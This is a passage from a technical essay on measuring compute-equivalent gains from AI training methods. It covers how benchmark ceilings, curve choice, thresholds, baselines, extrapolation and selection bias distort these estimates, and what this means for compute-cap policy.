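Errors in the score also raise the average multiplier, because near the ceiling an upward error changes the multiplier more than an equal downward error. Selection probably raises it further. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers are more likely to compare their method with larger untreated models when the comparison makes the method look good. The highest published multipliers may therefore come from tests on which extra compute happened to improve scores only a little.

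### Assuming the wrong curve

Extending a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of compute beyond the tested models can badly distort the multiplier. Take a technique with a true multiplier of 1,000 at every scale, on the same log-odds curve. At each scale the researcher tests two untreated models, the larger with ten times the compute of the smaller, applies the technique to the smaller one and extends a straight line through the two untreated scores:

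| Untreated scores | Treated score | Estimated multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% and 4.7% | 27% | 330 million |
| 27% and 50% | 88% | 440 |
| 73% and 88% | 98% | 47 |

The estimates fall by a factor of about seven million, even though the technique's effect never changes and the example has no measurement error. At the floor, the straight line starts out nearly flat, so it reaches 27% only at an enormous amount of compute. Near the ceiling, the line doesn't account for the flattening still to come.

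The estimates for Minerva, the version of PaLM with extra training on scientific text, show a similar spread. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on four benchmarks:

| | MATH | OCWCourses | MMLU-STEM | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training | 1,700 | 67 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra training and majority voting | 1,200,000 | 2,400 | 12 | 6 |

The largest estimates are for MATH and OCWCourses, the two hardest benchmarks, where a curve that is still flat would inflate them most. The extra training may have helped more with hard mathematics, but majority voting multiplies the estimate by about 700 on MATH and by 1.2 on GSM8K, and it is hard to believe that most of this gap is real. Davidson and colleagues themselves warn that benchmark scores often plateau or even fall with scale.

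A better curve reduces the problem without removing it. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modeled the accuracy Q as

−ln Q = A/C^α

This formula also gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose untreated models score 50% at some level of compute and 73% at ten times that level. Both the formula and a straight line in log-odds pass exactly through these two points, so the points aren't enough to determine which is right. But if a technique raises the smaller model from 50% to 95%, the log-odds line gives a multiplier of about 880, and the formula gives about 1,900.

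Wrong answer keys distort the curve too. If 4% of a test's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect model scores 96%. Suppose a technique raises a model's score from 90% to 94% on such a test. With a ceiling of 100%, this is a gain of 0.55 in log-odds, or a multiplier of 3.6 on the curve used above. With the correct ceiling of 96%, the gain is 1.14 and the multiplier is about 14. The error arises only because the researcher assumed a curve. Comparing the treated model directly with larger untreated ones would give the correct multiplier, because lowering every score by 4% preserves their order.

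Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate such ceilings from the scores by adding a constant to their formula. The fitted ceilings were plausible for three of their twelve benchmarks (90.3% for PIQA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 94.7% for LAMBADA) and stayed at 100% for seven. The other two were 77.6% for Winogrande and 51% for WebQS. The researchers consider these unlikely to be correct, since the models in the fit had scored too far below any ceiling for the fit to locate it. Accepting the Winogrande figure would mean assigning an infinite multiplier to any technique that got a model past 77.6%.

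### Two data points for an agent

Agent methods, which let a language model take actions and see the results, give some of the least reliable multipliers. LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has the model explore many possible sequences of actions, rate them and reflect on its failures. It scored 71 on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, compared with 32 for ReAct, an earlier agent method.

Davidson and colleagues converted this 39-point gain into a compute multiplier using the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under ordinary prompting. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher and had probably used about ten times as much training compute, so their estimate is 10^(39/15), or about 400.

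Everything in this calculation other than the two agent scores is uncertain. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. If the true compute ratio between them were 5 instead of 10, the result would be 66, and if it were 20, the result would be 2,400. If the gap between the models' scores were 12 points instead of 15, the result would be 1,800. The slope also comes from models answering without an agent program, but the calculation uses it to estimate how much compute a ReAct agent would need to match LATS. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it uses only two data points. They could make a safer comparison on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its prompt. That gives a multiplier above 10, though the compute figures are still guesses.

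### When no untreated model is good enough

If the treated model beats every untreated one, the data give only a lower bound on the multiplier, as with the InstructGPT estimate. How high that bound can be depends on the treated model's size. In a series that spans a factor of 100 in compute, applying a technique to the smallest model can show that the multiplier is above 100, but applying it to a model with a tenth of the largest one's compute can show only that it is above 10. The bounds can therefore fall as model size increases, even if the multiplier is constant.

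Gaps between the tested sizes can create the opposite trend. RETRO lets a model look up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. On one collection of web text, Davidson and colleagues report that a 172-million-parameter model with RETRO beat an untreated model with 1.5 billion parameters, for a multiplier of about 8. A 425-million-parameter model with RETRO beat an untreated one with 7.5 billion, for a multiplier of about 17. The multiplier may appear to double only because the series had no untreated model between 1.5 and 7.5 billion parameters. The smaller model's multiplier could be anything from about 9 to 44 and the larger model's anything above 18, so a constant multiplier of 20 fits both results.

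WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to use a web browser, shows how much a bound can depend on the starting model. In two comparisons, the larger model has 175 billion parameters and the multiplier is essentially the ratio of the two model sizes. One comparison starts from a model with 13 billion parameters and gives a multiplier of about 13. The other, on TruthfulQA, starts from 760 million parameters, adds a step that picks the best of several answers, and gives a multiplier of more than 220.

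### When the baseline stops improving

A larger baseline doesn't help if the baseline curve has reached a plateau. The multiplier grows without limit as the treated score approaches the plateau from below, and it is undefined when the treated score is above the plateau.

Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that a high multiplier may mean only that extra compute doesn't improve the score on that test. A technique that adds one point to a score that stays at 30% regardless of compute has an infinite multiplier, while one that adds 20 points to a score that rises steadily with compute might have a multiplier of 10. Some techniques also make new tasks possible. A bare language model can't run code or browse the web at any size, so there is no baseline to compare with an agent that does. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent methods instead, but that measures which agent is better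 rather than how much agents add.

The baseline can also get worse with scale, as some safety scores do. This made one estimate for chain-of-thought prompting meaningless. For a set of algebra problems called Aqua, Davidson and colleagues drew a line through the scores that models with 52 and 175 billion parameters got without the prompting, and the line sloped downward. The prompting raised the 52-billion model's score, and the line was that high only at a much smaller model size. The resulting multiplier was 0.05, even though the prompting helped.

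Prompting helped most on Aqua, yet a multiplier of 0.05, taken literally, means that it did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. The multiplier implies that the gain from prompting was about 2.5 times the drop between the two untreated models. If the untreated score had risen by as much as it fell, the estimate would have been 20.

When the slope is near zero, noise can determine whether the multiplier is above or below 1. Suppose prompting adds 10 points to the smaller model. The multiplier is about 190,000 if the larger untreated model scores one point higher than the smaller one, and about 1/190,000 if it scores one point lower. The estimates of 1.2 to 2 on the other seven datasets look more plausible, but each still depends on a slope fitted through two points, from the same two model sizes.

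### Badly trained baselines

The PaLM models show how much an undertrained baseline can inflate a multiplier. They were all trained on 780 billion tokens, about 13 per parameter for the 62-billion-parameter model but only 1.4 for the 540-billion-parameter one.

DeepMind's formula for loss, used earlier to compare the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules, can be used to estimate the size of this effect. It implies that a developer who divided compute optimally could move from the 62-billion-parameter model's loss to the 540-billion-parameter model's with about 3.2 times as much compute, instead of the 9 times that PaLM took. That would lower the estimate for chain-of-thought prompting from 9 to about 3.2, and the bound from Minerva's 8-billion-parameter model from 67 to about 19. These corrections are only approximate, because the formula describes loss on different text, not benchmark scores.

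A poorly trained small model causes the opposite error. Davidson and colleagues note that they would have underestimated the gain if PaLM's largest model had been compute-optimal and its smallest had trained on too much text for its size. The smallest model would then have used more compute than its score required, so the compute ratio between the two models would have been too small. If some baseline models are trained less efficiently than others, the multiplier will appear to change with scale for reasons unrelated to the technique.

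### The choice of threshold

Instead of starting from a treated model's score, researchers often choose a fixed level of performance and ask how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it. The answer can depend heavily on the level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how long better methods took to halve the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The last column converts their halving times into a yearly multiplier:

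| Accuracy threshold | Halving time (months) | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

Old methods can reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. But old methods may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard threshold, which makes better methods seem responsible for nearly all the progress.

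Some of the multiplier's dependence on the threshold is real. The transformer's multiplier over the LSTM is larger at a lower loss because the two curves diverge, and better measurement would not change that. But a jump in the multiplier from 4.7 to 250,000 when the threshold moves within a range of four percentage points suggests a plateau.

The main model in the same paper shows how a plateau could do this. Erdil and Besiroglu model accuracy as the product of two S-shaped functions, one of effective compute and one of effective data. If the data is fixed, the data function sets a ceiling on accuracy that more compute can't raise. With their fitted values, the ceiling is 85.6% for 2012 methods trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Those methods would need about 28 times as many images to reach 88%, so the multiplier at 88% is undefined on the original data.

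Just below the ceiling, the multiplier exists but is extremely sensitive to the chosen threshold and to small changes in the ceiling. In the fitted model, one year of progress after 2012 makes better use of compute and raises the ceiling by about 0.2 points. The yearly multiplier is then 3.0 at a threshold of 60%, 3.7 at 80%, 6.8 at 84% and about 5,000 at 85.5%, where the very small rise in the ceiling replaces an enormous amount of compute. The estimated rise is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the figure of 5,000 depends on an effect that may not exist.

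The choice of threshold probably also explains part of an older disagreement. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, as their threshold and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's main model, which uses no single threshold, gives a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the low threshold made progress look slower, though they also mention that Hernandez and Brown's reruns of old models may have benefited from newer software.

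A threshold should therefore lie within the range that both methods have reached, and results at several thresholds are more informative than a result at one. Staying within that range favors easier thresholds, which provide less evidence about the most capable models.

### Harder questions

A ceiling in the test is easy to recognize, and using a harder test moves strong models back to the steep part of the curve, where errors matter less. But it also moves weak models to the floor. Ho, Denain and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

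When a test's questions are all about equally difficult, scores rise steeply with capability and then saturate. Mixing easy and hard questions makes scores rise over a longer range but more gradually, so an error of the same size in points changes the multiplier more. Adding questions reduces the random part of that error but doesn't correct bad answer keys or a biased grader.

Switching to a harder test partway through a study also makes it hard to tell the effect of scale from the effect of the test. If a technique's multiplier is 20 for small models on an easy test and 5 for large models on a hard one, the gain may have shrunk with scale, or the technique may help less with the skills that the hard test requires. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to test some models on both.

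### Log-odds and a common capability scale

Log-odds give the curve a more realistic shape, which helps researchers estimate compute between or beyond the tested models, but they add no information. If a treated model and a larger untreated model both score 100%, both log-odds are infinite and the comparison is as uninformative as before.

Tests with a chance of guessing correctly also need a correction at the floor. Krajewski and colleagues use

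Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

where Q_random is the score from guessing. For several multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured it by training ten very small models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it came to 29%, not the 25% one would expect with four options. The difference matters near the floor. A raw score of 30% becomes 6.7% with the first correction that comes to mind, but only 1.4% with the measured one.

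Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, so that people who took different tests can be placed on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues apply a similar idea to 38 whole benchmarks, which lets them compare old and new models even though no single test suits both.

There is some evidence that the combined scale captures more than a typical benchmark does. The researchers compared it with time horizons, which measure how long a human would take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. Capability on the combined scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median benchmark explained 62%.

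Saturation can still affect the estimates. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data for those benchmarks come from the flat part of the curve. The researchers think this led them to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. Their basic formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, with no allowance for guessing or faulty questions, although they test other assumptions in an appendix. Because they use average scores instead of answers to single questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

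A single scale also measures the effect of a narrow technique poorly. If teaching a model to use a calculator raises only its arithmetic scores, how far it moves up the scale depends mostly on how many of the benchmarks involve arithmetic. Models have uneven strengths even without such a technique. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests reasoning about images.

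Finally, converting capability to compute still requires dividing by a slope. An error of 0.1 on the capability scale changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.8 with the average slope from the Llama models, and by a factor of 2.3 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. The ten most capable models were all within about 0.2 of each other, so an error of 0.1 is large compared with the differences between them. The common scale removes most of the distortion from ceilings but leaves the uncertainty about how much compute contributes to capability.

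### Continuous scores

A model may improve at a task long before it gets any answers right. The probability it assigns to the correct answer can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without changing its accuracy. A score based on these probabilities would show the improvement and could be used to estimate a multiplier while accuracy is still at its floor.

Several groups have used such scores to predict accuracy in two stages, first predicting the continuous score from compute and then predicting accuracy from that score. Krajewski and colleagues compared this with predicting accuracy directly. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curves to models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and tested them on larger ones. The direct formula's predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and those of the two-stage methods by 4.4 to 4.7. The two-stage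 curves often fitted the smaller models well but predicted the larger ones badly, which the researchers attribute to errors from the first stage growing in the second.

This result counts against using continuous scores to forecast accuracy, but a multiplier doesn't require the second stage, because a researcher can calculate it directly on the continuous score. However, the treatment may change how that score relates to accuracy. Several continuous scores tracked accuracy closely in the Apple team's data, but all the models had only been pretrained. The researchers warn that instruction tuning and preference training could change this relationship. If fine-tuning makes a model more confident in all its answers, its average log-probability could fall while its accuracy rises, as in the two-question example above.

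Repeated attempts can also lift a score off the floor. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each problem, one attempt at each of 200 problems will usually produce no successes. With 100 attempts per problem, the chance of solving a given problem at least once is 9.5%, so the model should solve about 19 of the 200. This works well for programs, which a computer can check automatically. However, Krajewski and colleagues found that the rate at which extra attempts improved the score depended on training compute. The number of attempts is therefore part of the test's definition, and a multiplier measured with one attempt may not match one measured with 100.

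An average that improves smoothly with scale can also hide irregular results on individual problems. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval from models with as little as a thousandth of its compute, but found that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. It may therefore be possible to calculate a multiplier for an average even when some of the problems in it have no usable baseline.

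### Reporting the range

None of these measures makes an exact multiplier possible near a ceiling. Across all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues missed by 2.0 points on average when predicting the scores of models with up to about seven times the compute. Its error on GSM8K was 5.6 points. In the earlier table, an error of 2 points is minor at a score of 50% but can change the multiplier more than threefold at 95%. The formula was tested under good conditions, with one training recipe throughout, many model sizes, and runs within 5 points of chance left out of the fit.

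An interval around the multiplier shows the loss of precision. A researcher can estimate one by resampling the test questions and the baseline models many times, refitting the curve and recalculating the multiplier each time. Krajewski and colleagues report average errors but no calibrated intervals, and suggest resampling as a next step.

Such intervals are lopsided. If a technique raises a model's score from 80% to 95%, give or take 2 points, the multiplier on the log-odds curve used above is about 36, with a range of 16 to 120. If the score rises to 98% instead, with the same uncertainty, the central estimate is about 320, but the range starts at 62 and has no upper limit, so it is more useful to report the multiplier as "at least 62".

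The baseline's slope also needs an interval. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with a multiplier of any size, and the gain in points is more informative to report.

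## How far a measured multiplier can be extrapolated

Researchers usually measure multipliers on small models, because training a large model both with and without a technique costs too much. But developers and forecasters want to know the multiplier for training runs that use thousands or millions of times as much compute. Even when the measurements avoid floors and ceilings, that multiplier depends on the slopes and shapes of the scaling curves with and without the technique, far beyond the data.

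### How errors grow with distance

Under the two-curve formula, an exponent ratio of r changes the multiplier by a factor of 10^(n(r − 1)) over n orders of magnitude of compute. If the estimate of r is off by d, the forecast is off by a factor of

10^(d × n)

An error of 0.1 in the ratio therefore becomes a 3.2-fold error in the multiplier after five orders of magnitude and a tenfold error after ten. It is easy to get the ratio wrong by 0.1. If the baseline exponent is 0.10, a researcher only has to measure the technique's exponent as 0.11 when it is really 0.10. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes the same effect for forecasts of loss, where uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the tested range on a logarithmic scale.

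A wider range of tests reduces the error. Suppose a researcher measures the multiplier at two scales, with a typical error of 10% each time, and draws a straight line through the results on a log-log plot. The forecast then has these typical errors:

| Compute ratio between the two tests | 10× beyond the larger test | 1,000× beyond | 100,000× beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
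| 1,000 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, accordingly recommend a few widely separated scales over many that are close together.

The table assumes that the multiplier follows a straight line, but the gain from replacing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's falls and then rises.

The exponent ratio also depends on the training setup, not only on the technique. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. In a small experiment with five model sizes, *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) reports exponents of 0.021 for AdamW and 0.005 for SGD. Taken literally, their ratio of 4.2 means AdamW's multiplier over SGD grows about 1,600-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. That experiment used a constant learning rate and a batch size of 1, whereas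 Gundlach and colleagues followed recent advice on how to make SGD work with transformers. A ratio measured in either setup may be a poor guide to how the multiplier changes for a developer who trains differently.

### The sensitivity of the 3,360-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of a 3,360-fold gain by 2023 depends on the gap between the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM. The fitted gap is 0.026. They made it 25% smaller and 25% larger, using two methods:

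| How the curve changes | Gap 25% smaller | Fitted gap | Gap 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 3,360 | 35,860 |
| Only the exponent changes | 17 | 3,360 | 2.16 million |

The second method gives a much wider range because it changes the exponent a in A × C^(−a) while keeping A fixed. A is the removable loss at a compute of 1 FLOP, so the line pivots around a point 16 orders of magnitude below the data used in the fit and shifts a lot even at the scale of the experiments. At 10^16 FLOP, the fitted LSTM line gives a removable loss of 3.4. If the LSTM's exponent absorbs the whole change in the gap, the altered lines give 4.3 and 2.6, even though the researchers had already measured the loss of LSTMs at that scale.

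Anchoring the line at a point within the experiments makes every version match the measured loss there, so the versions differ only in slope. The anchored range is therefore more informative than the unanchored one, but it still spans a factor of 74.

The 25% change is an arbitrary choice, so neither range is a confidence interval. The reported 95% margin on the LSTM's exponent is 0.001, and a change of that size would move the anchored total by a factor of about 1.4. A 25% change in the gap is more than six times that margin. But the margin reflects only the scatter around the fitted line, and Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the data and the irreducible loss. Of these, they tested the irreducible loss, and assuming values from 1.6 to 2.2 for all three model families mattered much less than changing the exponent. In every version they tried, the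 transformer and the switch to Chinchilla scaling made up most of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The extrapolation also extends past the 2023 budget. The estimate implies that an LSTM would need about 1,400 times that budget, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, to match a retro transformer. The largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the LSTM line extends about eight orders of magnitude beyond its data, although the fitted points span only about one.

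Most multipliers involve a small extrapolation of this kind. At the largest scale tested, a better method usually beats every baseline model, so researchers have to extend the baseline curve to find a match. Qiu and colleagues did this for their optimizers by drawing a line through the two nearest AdamW results. With a multiplier of 1.4, the line extends only about 0.15 orders of magnitude, so this adds little error. Qiu and colleagues also warn that their rule for adjusting the learning rate may stop working at larger scales, which would be a bigger problem for a forecast.

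### Tuning and irreducible loss

The reliability of the slope depends on how many settings researchers try at each model size. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to language models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With 4 or 16 random combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but predicted poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

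Limited tuning can create a false trend in a multiplier. If a new technique needs more careful tuning than the baseline, a limited search will make it look worse than it is, especially at small scales. The measured multiplier will then rise as models grow and good settings become easier to find, even if the multiplier between the two fully tuned methods is constant.

Long extrapolations are risky even after thorough tuning. The test model was about eight times as large as the largest model in the fit, and would need about 60 times the compute if training text grew in proportion to model size. To examine longer extrapolations, Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to different samples of 128 runs. The laws agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Small models' losses are too far above that limit to estimate it precisely.

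The problem is especially serious for multipliers if the irreducible loss is estimated separately for each method. If the technique's estimate is slightly lower than the baseline's, models using the technique are eventually predicted to reach a loss that the baseline never can, and the multiplier becomes infinite. If it is slightly higher, the predicted multiplier eventually falls below 1 and keeps falling. Any difference between the two estimates, even if it is only noise, leads to one of these predictions at a large enough scale.

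Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalize before each layer's computation, which is now the standard design, with older ones that normalize after it. The standard design scaled better across the sizes they tested, but the extrapolation depended on what they assumed about irreducible loss. The fits predicted that the older design would eventually overtake the standard one if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one. Lourie and colleagues favored the standard design because it did better where they had data and was easier to tune.

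A shared irreducible loss is the better default for models tested on the same text. Leaving out the irreducible loss altogether causes a different error, which *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tests on Pythia, a public family of language models. A power law without this term, fitted to the smaller models, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding the term cut the average error from 22% to 6% on one version of Pythia and from 22% to 10% on another.

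### Choosing the reference algorithm

A forecast also depends on the baseline for the new method. In the mixture-of-experts series of Gundlach and colleagues, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

Both results follow from one chain. The multiplier of the mixture-of-experts model over the LSTM is

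m(C) = 2 × m_dense(2C)

where m_dense is the multiplier of the dense transformer over the LSTM. The factor of 2 is constant, so all the growth comes from the second factor, which increases with compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the growth in compute for notable models at 4.1 times a year. With the exponents they fitted, that alone would raise the multiplier over LSTMs by roughly 70% a year, close to the 63% they report. Nobody has to invent anything for this to happen.

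Extending the LSTM trend to 2028 would therefore give a large number that is useless to a developer who already trains transformers. The developer needs to know how much better next year's methods will be than this year's, which the trend doesn't show. An LSTM baseline is useful for historical questions, such as how much compute the transformer has saved since 2017.

Even a small change in the baseline can meaningfully change a multiplier. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* found that Muon was still about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, a close variant of AdamW. A developer who could use NAdamW would therefore gain little or nothing from Muon at that scale.

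### Why gains do not multiply

Forecasts often multiply the gains from separate techniques, but in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues this overstated the combined gain. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9x gain instead of the predicted 21.7x, or about two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. The changes made to the transformer since 2017 gave 1.33x instead of 3.55x, or less than a quarter on the same scale.

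Some techniques only work together. Suppose two changes double efficiency as a pair but do nothing separately. Removing either one from the new system halves efficiency, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time measures two multipliers of 2 and multiplies them to predict a total of 4, when the true total is 2. Other techniques overlap. If either change alone doubles efficiency and adding the other does nothing more, an experimenter who adds each one separately to the old system also predicts 4. Removing them one at a time from the new system would suggest that neither does anything.

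Whether a technique helps at all can depend on what it is combined with. Gundlach and colleagues note that the Adam optimizer makes transformers more efficient, yet most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers.

The same correction could apply to the gains that Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers. Their small-scale total of about 76 includes published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers. If those three overlap with the other changes as much as the measured changes overlap with each other, the total would be about 36. But nobody has measured that overlap, or how it changes with scale. Experiments that scale up the whole combination are therefore a better basis for forecasting the combined effect of several techniques.

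### Selection bias in historical data

Historical estimates avoid some of these problems because they use complete models that developers built, including very large ones. But developers may choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could badly distort the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

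Their model assumes that everyone who trains a model in the same year has equally good methods, but some developers are ahead of others. If those with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates progress. If good methods instead let developers get good results with less data, models trained on little data do surprisingly well. The fit then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress by attributing too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

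Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, running 1,000 simulations for each strength of correlation. The true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the sizes of these errors depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which he had to assume.

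Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the real bias leads to overestimates. Controlled experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so the historical estimate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

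A ninefold correction is probably far too large. The correction divides the rate, so applying it to the whole estimate would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, about 3, which is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in very small models. Part of the gap between the exponents arises because the historical model omits the irreducible loss, which flattens the curve. In DeepMind's formula, for example, the exponent for data is 0.28, but the total loss of a very large model trained on 10 billion tokens falls as if the exponent were about 0.08. Omitting the irreducible loss also shrinks the estimated effect of time, so much of the error cancels when that effect is divided by the exponent.

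Selection could still matter and could also produce false evidence about scale. If developers with the best methods train the largest models, performance will rise more steeply with compute across the industry than within any one training recipe. To address this, Whitfill prefers experiments that assign compute or methods at random. Failing that, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their methods.

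### Progress when compute stops growing

If the value of new methods depends on scale, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow progress in methods. Using an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that methods improved efficiency by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling it about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the factor would have been only 155, with a doubling about every 13 months. The current version's fits would give smaller totals in both cases, and the 21,400 figure also covers a period that ends later than the one for the estimate of 3,360. The research group's summary, MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also refers to an extrapolation to 2025.

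Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the transformer. Forethought points out that progress at constant compute would have been far slower without the transformer.

One proposed international agreement to limit AI development would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research into better methods, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold each year. At that rate, the cap would allow the equivalent of 243 times as much compute after five years. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. Forethought concludes that a cap on compute would last longer than its supporters thought, which weakens the case for restricting research.

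The reverse policy, scaling up compute while holding back progress in methods, looks harder because techniques whose gains grow with scale become easier to notice as training runs get larger. Forethought gives the example of a world that never discovered the transformer. In that world, even a bad implementation would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

Forethought doesn't claim that future progress at constant compute must be slow. Each increase in scale may make new techniques worth finding, and the supply of useful techniques at 10^27 or 10^32 FLOP could be very different from what researchers found at smaller scales. Scale dependence lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, but it also makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress.

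Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the slowdown with a deliberately extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. They replace it with

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 achieves nothing more, whereas the usual model would give 100,000.

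One counterargument is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scales because growing compute made those methods worth finding. If compute stopped growing, researchers (or AI systems doing the research) would look for ways to get more from small training runs.

One figure in their paper supports this. They report that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At a fixed level of performance, that is a doubling in efficiency about every nine months. None of this gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Faster software can shorten training time without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so the reduction in FLOP may be smaller. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that, apart from the transformer, progress at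 small scales has been very slow.

### Testing predictions on new models

The most direct check on an extrapolation is to predict the result of a larger training run from a fit that excludes it. Several recent studies have done this for loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law to particle-physics models trained with up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then predicts five models trained with up to 113 times as much. *Skaling* (2026) uses low-compute language-model runs to predict 112 high-compute ones and compares several formulas. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicts models with 60 to 600 million, including some trained on the same text many times.

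The predictions were mostly close, but a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. The last column below converts the loss errors into compute, using the modern transformer curve of Gundlach and colleagues at a 2023 budget. The conversion is only illustrative because the studies used different data.

| Test | Typical error in loss | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|
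| *Predict before you train* | 0.26% | 1.1-fold |
| *Skaling*, with its own formula | 0.60% | 1.25-fold |
| *Skaling*, with DeepMind's formula | 2.3% | 2.4-fold |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | about 8% | more than 10-fold |

If the predictions for treated and untreated models are both too high or both too low, some of the error cancels in the multiplier. These tests don't show how much cancels, because they predict the loss of single models, not the gap between two methods. Both rows for *Skaling* use the same runs, so they show that the choice of formula can matter as much as the quality of the data.

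In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a relationship fitted to earlier models holds for later ones. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and evaluated another 2,400 models themselves. Most of these models had been post-trained, and the researchers wanted to estimate how well such a model could score given the compute used to pretrain its base model. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at every level of compute. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

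On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models scored above the curve too often on a set of hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions. The curves fitted to the leaderboard also stayed above the best scores of the additional models, including some released as late as March 2026, with mathematics again the main exception.

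This is encouraging for forecasts over time, but it is a weak test of extrapolation to larger models. When comparing periods, Zhang and colleagues used only the range of compute that both periods covered, so they never tested whether the curves predict scores at a larger scale. The periods were also mostly three months apart. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve only about 1.3-fold in three months, which would barely move most scores. And a curve meant to lie above 98% of scores can't lie above more than 100% of them, so one that is too high misses its target by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers also used a second measure of error that penalizes such curves, and it too was stable on those four benchmarks.

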